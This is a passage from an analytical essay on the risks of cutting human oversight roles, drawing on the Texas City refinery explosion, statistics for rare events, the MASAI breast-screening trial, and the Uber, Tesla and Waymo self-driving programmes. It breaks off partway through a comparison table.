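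In the morning the shift directors met and agreed not to start the unit, because they believed the storage tanks were full. Nobody told the crew. The board operator understood that the heavier liquid was not to go to storage, and so closed the tower's outlet valve for it. Feed began flowing into the tower at 9:51 a.m. At 10:47 the one experienced supervisor left for a family emergency, and nobody qualified took over. The tower's level gauge, which the crew had reported as faulty before the start-up, then showed the level falling while the tower filled.

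| Time | Actual level in the tower | Level shown by the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 67 feet | 8.7 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 98 feet | 8.4 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 140 feet | 8.0 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 158 feet | 7.9 feet |

At about 1:14 p.m. the tower overflowed. Relief valves sent the liquid to an old vent stack with no flare to burn it off, and the liquid shot out of the top. The vapour exploded at 1:20, probably after an idling pickup truck ignited it. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the base of the stack.

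A second board operator would have seen the same false gauge and probably shared the same habits. In more than three-quarters of the start-ups over the previous five years, crews had let the level run above the gauge's range. Using the gauge alone, the two operators would have been very likely to make the same errors. But the control system also showed flows. At 10:10 it indicated 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 coming out, though almost nothing was actually leaving. The two readings were on different screens, and a man running three units had little time to compare them. A colleague assigned only to the start-up would have had three hours to do so. The operator became concerned about the lack of outflow at around 12:40, talked to an experienced colleague and began opening the valve, but by then it was too late. A second person at the board would probably have raised the concern earlier.

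That person was missing partly because of the budget and partly because of how managers had assigned staff. Two technicians who knew the unit well were at the refinery that day, but managers had assigned them to a neighbouring unit. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, published shortly before the final report, BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety, and its own investigation did not name funding decisions as a root cause. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, a BP spokesman agreed that the accident was preventable but said he did not understand the basis for some of the board's comments.

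BP's denial is hard to accept for the refinery as a whole, even if the budget only partly explains who was at the control board that morning. Maintenance spending at Texas City did rise by a third in 2003 and 2004, and the refinery spent more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. But the CSB replies that much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. In a 2002 retrospective analysis, BP itself had attributed the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending.

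Outsiders bore some of the harm, and fines had given BP little reason to prevent it. In the 20 years before the explosion, incidents at the refinery killed at least 10 people, and OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, collected $77,860 in penalties. But the explosion caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses. If the loss in the worked example were that large, the second operator would prevent $9 million of harm a year, and the post would pay for itself even if the firm bore only 6% of the loss. A firm that believed those numbers would have kept the post to save money.

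BP's managers had no such numbers. The unit's formal hazard reviews had not identified that overfilling this tower could send liquid out of the stack. If nobody has listed a danger, a budget includes the cost of a safeguard against it but no value for preventing it.

### Drift and hindsight

Critics of drift theories object that drift is visible only after an accident. An investigator who works backwards from an explosion will always find a trail of small compromises, because every large organisation makes them. These theories can also be hard to refute. Rasmussen argued that if an extra precaution had prevented the event that set off a disaster, something else would very likely have set it off later. If no disaster follows, a proponent can always say that the organisation has not yet reached the boundary of safe operation.

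Some of the evidence from Texas City supports the critics. An independent panel found significant process safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, but only Texas City had an explosion that killed 15 people. Anyone who knew how often workers died at the refinery could have made even the most striking warning without a theory of drift. That warning came in a business plan dated 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, which said the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". In the previous 30 years, 23 workers had died there, or one every 16 months on average.

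Defenders answer that the theory predicts the direction of drift but not the date of an accident, and that people can observe the pressures and the state of the defences beforehand. Rasmussen assumes this in his main recommendation, which is to identify the boundaries of safe operation and make them visible to the people working near them. At Texas City, some of the signs were specific and came early. A 2002 study warned of a possible major accident, citing more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years. The CSB also notes that leaks and similar losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, BP's executives were reassured by the personal injury rate, which reached a record low in 2004.

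These signs are evidence against the claim that nobody could have known, but one refinery can't show how often drift ends in disaster. To find that out, researchers would have to record the state of the defences at many plants under cost pressure, then track which have accidents and which don't. Without such a study, the theory gives managers good reason to check whether their safeguards still work, but they can't use it to judge how close they are to an accident.

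### Better uses for the money

An economist could accept all of this and still favour cutting the post. Suppose the $100 million accident in the example would kill five people. The second operator then prevents 0.03 deaths a year, or one every 33 years, at nearly $17 million per life saved, ignoring the injuries and damage the post also prevents. If better road barriers would save a life for $5 million, the same budget could save more than three times as many people. In that case, a rule that protected every existing safety post would lead to more deaths.

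The money may also be better spent elsewhere in the same plant. The tower at Texas City had no automatic device to shut off the feed when the level rose too high. HSE had recommended one after a similar accident at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. Suppose such a device cut the yearly risk in the example from 1% to 0.1%, and a second operator then cut the remaining risk by the same proportion as before, to 0.04%. The operator would cost $500,000 a year but prevent only $60,000 of harm, and the firm would be right to cut the post.

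This argument is sound, but it justifies a cut only if the employer spends the savings on something better. The Texas City refinery did not do this. Between 1998 and 1999 it also cut its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by 45%, or $33 million. In 2002 engineers asked whether a new flare line should be large enough to serve the unit that later exploded. The refinery manager kept to the original plan, which allowed a narrower pipe and saved $150,000.

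## What a clean record can and cannot prove

A clean safety record is only a weak argument for cutting a plant's second operator, though a bad record would be a strong argument against it. Employers who want to make the cut can usually point to a clean record. They might argue that one person should be enough because the plant has run for ten years without a serious accident. But serious accidents are rare even at plants with poor safeguards, and the second operator was on duty throughout those ten years.

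### Rare accidents and the rule of three

When keyhole surgery became popular, some surgeons reported long series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a rule that the statistician James Hanley had described in 1983. If an event has not happened in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications therefore cannot rule out a complication rate of 3%.

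The rule of three follows from a calculation. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. If the true probability were higher than 3/n, n trials without the event would have less than a 5% chance of happening.

If a fleet of self-driving cars has driven a million miles without killing anyone, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 deaths per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. The US average in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to the official estimate in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, so the upper limit is about 270 times the average. Even a fleet 100 times as deadly as the average driver would have a one in three chance of driving its first million miles without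 a death.

The argument became well known in the car industry in 2016, when *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they were safe. Google's fleet had then driven about 1.3 million miles. The table gives the report's results, using US rates for 2013 as the human benchmark.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
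|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, if no such event happens during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the benchmark, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance needed would rise to 215 billion miles, because a smaller difference takes more driving to detect. These figures are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as exactly known and fixed, when it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

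Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the shortest of the distances for deaths, having driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. At the national average rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to analyse deaths separately. Its evidence is strong for more common events. Its cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 that it would expect from human drivers on similar roads. They had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

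Some statisticians object that the rule of three is too pessimistic because it gives an upper limit rather than a best estimate. Nobody who had inspected a carefully built car would expect it to kill 300 people per 100 million miles. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts multiply several such limits, which can mislead people comparing two options. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends combining the clean record with everything else the analyst knows.

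That advice is sound, but it helps an employer with a clean record less than it may seem to. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to self-driving cars. The method starts with the confidence that engineers can justify before any road test, then adds the evidence from the miles driven, while avoiding optimistic assumptions about what the engineers don't know. In a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who worked on later versions of the method wrote that strong claims were still hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depended heavily on confidence beforehand. An employer who relies on prior knowledge therefore has to produce the design, the interlocks and the test results. Those might well justify cutting an oversight role, but the years without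 incident add little to them.

### The quiet years after a cut

Managers often defend a cut by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong since. If a plant with two operators averages one serious accident a decade, and removing one operator doubles that rate, the plant still has a 55% chance of going three years without an accident after the cut. If the cut made no difference, the chance would be 74%.

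These two percentages are too close together to show much about whether the cut raised the risk. A manager who initially saw a 50% chance that the cut had doubled the accident rate should still put that chance at 43% after three years without an accident. To rule out a doubled rate with 95% confidence, the plant would need 15 years without an accident, and it would have only a 22% chance of going that long even if the cut were harmless.

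An accident soon after a cut is also weak statistical evidence that the cut increased the risk. The chance of at least one accident within three years is 26% if the rate has not changed and 45% if it has doubled. Opponents of a cut who treat the first accident as proof make the same mistake as managers who treat a clean record as proof. But an accident leaves much more to investigate than a quiet year does. Investigators can use the wreckage, logs and witnesses to work out whether a second person would have had the time and information to prevent it.

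Accident records from a whole industry can show an increase in risk that one plant's record cannot. If 100 such plants made the same cut, they would have about 60 accidents in three years instead of 30, a difference far too large to put down to chance. But someone would have to record which plants had made the cut and check that they didn't already have the best equipment. The US railroad regulator has had trouble comparing one-person and two-person train crews because it lacked suitable accident data.

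### A record earned with two people

An employer cannot tell from a longer accident record how often dangerous errors occur. While a checker is on duty, the accident rate is the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share the checker misses, and the record gives only this product. The employer needs to know the rate of dangerous errors itself, because after the checker leaves, every one of them can become an accident.

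A crash record alone can't show whether safety operators are still needed, however many miles it covers. Suppose two fleets of test cars, each with an operator in every car, both have one crash per million miles. In the first, the software makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles, and the operators catch 99 of them. In the second, the software makes only one, and the operators, who stopped paying attention long ago, catch nothing. Removing the operators would multiply crashes by 100 in the first fleet and leave the crash rate unchanged in the second.

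The number of times the operators stepped in would immediately distinguish the two fleets. It is also much easier to estimate than the crash rate, because interventions are far more common than crashes. Yet many employers do not record it, and the US Navy had no such count for the engine settings on its carriers.

Developers of self-driving cars have made more of an effort. Kalra and Paddock describe how a company can analyse each takeover afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed if the operator had not intervened. California requires companies that test such cars to report every year on disengagements, when the automated driving stops and a person takes control. Zhao, Robu and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's data to study how the frequency of takeovers changed as the company updated its software.

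A raw count of interventions can overstate or understate the danger. Operators of self-driving cars often take over as a precaution when the car would have managed, so the count may overstate the danger. It also leaves out anything the second person prevents without visibly intervening, such as a mistake the captain notices because the copilot asked a question. A count of zero can mean that there was nothing to catch or that nobody was looking, as with the hospital nurses who supplied a second signature without repeating the check. To tell these apart, an employer can plant some known errors and see how many the checker finds.

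When the first worker is a person, removing the second may also change how often the first makes mistakes. In the laboratory experiments on shared monitoring, people who believed they were alone checked more than people with a partner, so a lone operator may partly make up for the lost second check. But an operator who also takes on a colleague's duties may do worse than before, like the man at Texas City who was running three units.

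Waymo's driverless miles avoid much of this confounding. No operator was in the car to correct the software's errors, so these miles are direct evidence about driving without one, and much stronger evidence than the same distance with somebody at the wheel. But remote staff did help the cars, so the record can't show that Waymo could safely do without them. The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and it uses separate tests to decide whether each new release is ready.

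### The MASAI trial

Breast screening offers one of the best examples of researchers properly testing the removal of an oversight role. In Sweden, where radiologists are in short supply, two of them normally read every mammogram. The second reader is there to catch cancers the first one misses, but some get past both. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's programme detects about 70% of cancers, even with double reading. Researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University ran the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) to test whether software could decide which mammograms needed the second reader.

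Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

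Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the number of readings fell by 44%, which implies that nearly nine mammograms in ten had a single human reader. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers, at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under double reading.

Finding more cancers does not by itself prove that screening has improved, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. These include cancers that a second reader might have caught. In January 2026 Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that there were 1.55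 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (82 cases) and 1.76 with double reading (93 cases).

The trial did not establish the 12% reduction in interval cancers that several news reports announced. Its confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had set out to show only that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%, and the result narrowly meets that standard. A 20% rise would have meant about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. Whether a possible harm of that size is acceptable in exchange for saving so much of the radiologists' time is a value judgement, and an employer planning to remove an oversight role should make it before seeing the results.

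The other results make a harmful effect less likely. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of the cancers that were eventually diagnosed, compared with 73.8% under double reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48). Many Swedish regions have started to use the method.

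The trial's size was essential. With a tenth as many women, the same difference would have appeared as about 8 interval cancers against 9, which is consistent with anything from a two-thirds fall in the rate to more than a doubling. A hospital could truthfully have reported "no significant difference" while knowing almost nothing about the risk. Claims that cutting an oversight role made no measurable difference often rest on counts this small.

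MASAI also does not show that one radiologist is as good as two. The researchers replaced most second readings with software that sorted the mammograms and helped the remaining reader, and they kept two readers for the cases it scored as highest risk. A clinic that dropped the second reader without using the software could not cite the trial as evidence.

Before the trial of 100,000 women, the researchers had also run the software on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later developed interval cancer (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*). During the trial, they did an interim safety check after 80,033 women had taken part. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that by then radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically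 significant, but it was enough to show that detection had not fallen.

### Where such a trial is impossible

MASAI could answer its question because cancers are common enough to count. Doctors diagnosed 175 interval cancers among the women in the trial and found several times as many at screening. If half of a group of plants kept the second operator and half cut the post, researchers would need about 25,000 plant-years to collect 175 accidents at the rates in the earlier budget example (0.4% a year with the second operator and 1% without). Perhaps 40 accidents would be enough to detect a difference this large, but collecting them would still take more than 5,000 plant-years, or 500 plants for over a decade. Each accident could kill several people, so no regulator would let the trial continue for long.

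Doctors also learn fairly soon whether a mammogram was misread, since a missed cancer usually becomes apparent. Many review layers produce no such feedback. If a company's software approves a product feature that exposes some users' private data, the users may never trace the harm to the feature, and the company may never hear of it. If a human reviewer blocks the feature, nobody finds out what it would have done. An employer can count thousands of such reviews and still not know how many decisions were right.

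Randomisation gave MASAI a fair comparison group, and employers could use it more often than they do. A hospital, for example, can assign wards by lot to single or double checks. Managers who choose where to cut a post first will tend to choose the quietest sites, where any arrangement would look safe. The non-randomised studies of AI in breast screening have a similar weakness. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes one in which detection rose by 17% and reading work fell by 34%. The result is encouraging, but the women who had AI-supported screening may have differed from the others in ways that affected it.

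### Near misses and simulation

When accidents are too rare to measure reliably, people count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. If near misses and accidents have the same causes, a change that doubles one should roughly double the other, and the increase will be visible much sooner in near misses.

The counts are hard to compare, though, because near misses are less clearly defined than deaths. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles for autonomous vehicles, using the mileage that companies report to California. This is slightly lower than the rate for human drivers, who have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But the autonomous vehicle incidents include near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police, and they come from several jurisdictions,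 while the mileage comes only from California. Both problems make autonomous vehicles look worse than they are, by an unknown amount.

Even the human benchmark depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo points out that in 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that counts each of its own vehicles in a crash should compare itself with the higher figure.

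Employers can also count the wrong events, as BP did when it treated its personal injury rate as a sign of safety before the Texas City explosion. The second person is often the one who notices and reports a near miss. After that role is cut, reports may fall because fewer people are watching, and managers may mistake the decline for an improvement in safety. Automatic recordings, such as a car's sensor data or a plant's pressure logs, are more trustworthy because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

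Simulation lets developers test rare dangers without waiting for them to occur. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo would have had to drive billions of miles to meet that many potentially fatal situations on the road.

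These results are good evidence that the software does not repeat the mistakes that kill people on the road, such as speeding or driving drunk. They are much weaker evidence about mistakes that only software makes, because a collection of human crashes contains none. A simulation also covers only the situations somebody thought to include. A simulator built from Texas City's hazard reviews, for instance, would have left out the overflow that led to the explosion.

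Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, tests of specific scenarios and small pilot programmes alongside road driving, but expected that even all of these might not establish safety before self-driving cars went on sale. An employer planning a staffing cut can reduce the uncertainty by checking such methods against each other. If a simulation predicts that a lone operator will need help once a month, the employer can keep the second operator on duty for a few months to see whether the prediction is roughly right.

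## Self-driving vehicles: from two operators to one to none

Developers of self-driving cars put two operators in many of their test cars, then one, and some now use none. Uber went from two to one in autumn 2017, and about five months later one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Waymo and Tesla have since removed the remaining operator from many of their cars and employ staff who help remotely. How much safety each company gave up depended on how much its software still needed the operator.

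### The Tempe crash

Until September 2017, Uber's self-driving division put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, ready to take over, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The other, an event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, monitored the car's path and noted anything unusual. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that the tagger called out road signs, looked for abnormal driving and kept in touch with the base.

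Uber then fitted a tablet that let an operator record an event with one or two touches. In September and October 2017 it merged the two jobs. Uber told investigators that the tablet had made recording events simple enough for one person, and that the merger allowed it to run more test cars. The same number of operators could now staff up to twice as many cars, which was similar to a saving, though Uber did not describe it as one. The remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

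Uber had rules to keep that person alert. Operators had to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. A camera filmed them, and they could lose their jobs for using a phone. But supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. With so few checks, supervisors probably missed many more. Merging the two operators' jobs also made reports less likely, because nobody else was in the car to see the phone.

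Uber's crash record gave little warning. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, the cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of these. But by the statistical rule of three, 50,000 loops without a death could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of one death in 17,000 loops. An average human driver would kill someone about once in 8 million loops.

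On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 44-year-old operator was on her second lap of a loop she had driven 73 times. She had no disciplinary record and had earned a bonus for her work in the last quarter of 2017. Her phone was streaming a television show. Using video of her, investigators found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash but 23.5 minutes earlier. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

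A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from a crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered them.

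| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay out of the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still out of the car's path | Kept looking down |
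| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held back braking for one second | Looked up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

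### Safeguards that relied on the operator

Uber relied mainly on the operator for emergency braking. When the software calculated that the car needed to brake hard, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm and did not alert the operator during that second. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

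The car, a Volvo XC90, also had its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard XC90 on a closed course. The car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

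Uber had an engineering reason for each of these decisions, but together they left one person as the only safeguard that could have stopped the car in time. Rasmussen's account of how redundant defences degenerate fits the case well. Holding back the brakes and removing the second operator were each reasonable if the remaining operator was alert, but nobody was checking whether that was true. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed one layer of redundancy by disabling Volvo's system and another by removing the second operator, while testing software that everyone expected to make mistakes.

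After the crash, Uber resolved the technical obstacles to keeping Volvo's emergency braking on by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system would have priority.

### Would a second operator have prevented the death?

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. The board also found that removing the second operator had reduced redundancy and made the poor oversight more harmful, but it did not find that a second operator would certainly have prevented the death.

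An attentive person in the driver's seat would probably have had enough time to react. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, with the woman in plain view, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react. But an event tagger might have been looking at a laptop. Even a tagger who saw her could probably only have shouted a warning, and the operator would have needed part of the remaining time to understand it.

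A second person might have helped more by being present earlier in the trip. An operator would find it harder to watch television beside a colleague who is supposed to report it, and the NTSB noted that the second operator served as a reminder of the first one's responsibilities. This would not have worked with every pair, since bored colleagues can agree to ignore the rules, and social loafing can make both less careful.

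The extra workload probably mattered less in this crash. The operator told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the impact, but its data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. The one in the passenger seat did the tagging and watched the road. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also cut its maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and set up a separate safety department. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

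Because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell how much safety the second operator added. Watching the video that Uber was already recording might have been the cheapest remedy.

### Automation complacency

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had plainly broken the rules, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But even highly motivated people struggle to watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. They also get out of practice at the task, although taking over in an emergency requires more skill than usual.

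*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. People are most prone to it when the automation is consistently reliable and other tasks compete for their attention. In an experiment Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993, people ran several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, they missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People whose only task was monitoring detected the failures well.

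The result for people with a single task counts against Uber's merger of its two operator roles, which gave the person watching the road a second job. The evidence is only modest, because the sessions lasted half an hour and Uber's operators worked shifts of eight hours or more. Sumwalt (2019), then the NTSB's chairman, told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that drivers monitor automation poorly and often disengage for long periods.

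Operator complacency cancels out part of the benefit of better software. Suppose a car's software makes one dangerous error every 100 miles, and an alert operator misses 1% of these errors. The car then crashes once every 10,000 miles. Engineers improve the software so that it errs only once every 10,000 miles, but the operator gets bored and now misses half of the errors. The car now crashes once every 20,000 miles, so a hundredfold improvement in the software has only halved the crash rate.

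Removing the operator would have multiplied crashes by 100 at the start of this example, but would only double them at the end. A car that crashed every 10,000 miles would still be far more dangerous than a human driver, so a manager would be wrong to see the smaller increase as proof that the operator is no longer worth having. The operator's inattention is a good reason to improve the monitoring, but it doesn't show that the software is ready to drive alone.

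### Tesla's removal of safety monitors

Tesla began its robotaxi service with a safety monitor in the front seat of each car. It started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post that tallies the crash reports companies file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The change seems to have taken months. On 20 August, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* that progress had been slow but that the fleet in Austin, Texas, now appeared to be fully autonomous.

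On 3 September Tesla put a few Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a person on board could not drive one in an emergency. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the regulator opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards. Uber returned to public roads after only nine months with two people in each car, but Tesla would have to refit its Cybercabs before it could put operators back in charge of them.

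Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless crashes began in May 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. By the end of September the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles, with about 12 reported crashes per million. Like other incident counts, this one includes minor bumps, so it can't be compared with police-reported crashes for human drivers.

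The counts also cannot show whether removing the monitors made the cars less safe. The driverless fleet was growing, so some rise in crashes was to be expected, and cars with and without monitors covered different distances. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than mileage. That may be true, but monthly counts of three to nine crashes can vary a lot by chance.

Some of the crashes would be hard to blame on the missing monitor. In September a Tesla robotaxi hit a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone in Dallas, and a monitor in the front seat might not have noticed the pothole in time either. One of the two riders reportedly sought medical care. The Machine Record's database entry, *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, lists a minor injury with hospitalisation.

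Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight Cybercab crashes in the two months after the launch. Four of them occurred in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two with reported injuries occurred in high-speed tests with a driver on board. Tesla had put drivers in the car for the riskier driving, so this comparison does not show that drivers make the car more dangerous.

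### Crashes under remote control

Tesla moved part of the monitor's job to people outside the car. Engineers distinguish remote assistance, in which a person advises the software, from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on seven companies' answers to his questions.

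Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, three of them after 22 January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the operator took over. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Amazon's Zoox since 2021 describes a crash of this kind.

In two of the five reports, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the relevant field, so readers could learn of one only from the written account. Tesla had started marking the field by July, and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a report that formally classified one crash as a remote-operator collision.

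Five crashes are too few to show that remote driving is dangerous, especially as nobody outside Tesla knows how often its staff do it. But remote drivers face a signal delay that a monitor in the car does not. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels more than four feet in that time. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delays were.

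### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo began running some cars with nobody in the driver's seat soon after Uber merged its two operator jobs into one. It announced in November 2017 that it was doing this in Chandler, a suburb near Tempe, at first with an employee in the back. It opened driverless rides in the Phoenix area to the general public in October 2020. In later cities it has usually started with operators at the wheel, then carried employees without an operator, and then members of the public.

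Going from one operator to none may be less risky than going from two to one, though it sounds bolder. A car with nobody at the wheel has to handle its own emergencies, so Waymo could not rely on an operator's reactions as part of its braking system, as Uber had done. Waymo also limited the harm a mistake could cause by starting in a small area and expanding gradually.

Waymo's remote agents advise the software but do not drive. About half work in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo requires the overseas agents to have a local driving licence but not an American one. The average delay is 250 milliseconds for overseas agents and 150 for those in the United States. Only a US team that responds to crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped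 car.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene, but figures Waymo published in February 2026 allow a rough upper estimate of the time its agents spend helping on each ride. Waymo had 70 agents on duty at any time, or 11,760 hours of work a week, and its cars gave about 400,000 rides a week. This is less than two minutes of agents' time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. A car therefore drives without human help for most of a typical trip.

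The ratio of one agent to 43 vehicles somewhat overstates each agent's workload, because it includes parked cars. Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week. If its cars average 20 mph, about 1,200 of them are moving at any time, or 17 for each agent.

| Arrangement | Vehicles per worker | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Uber until autumn 2017 | 0.5 | Watches the road or records events, from inside the car |
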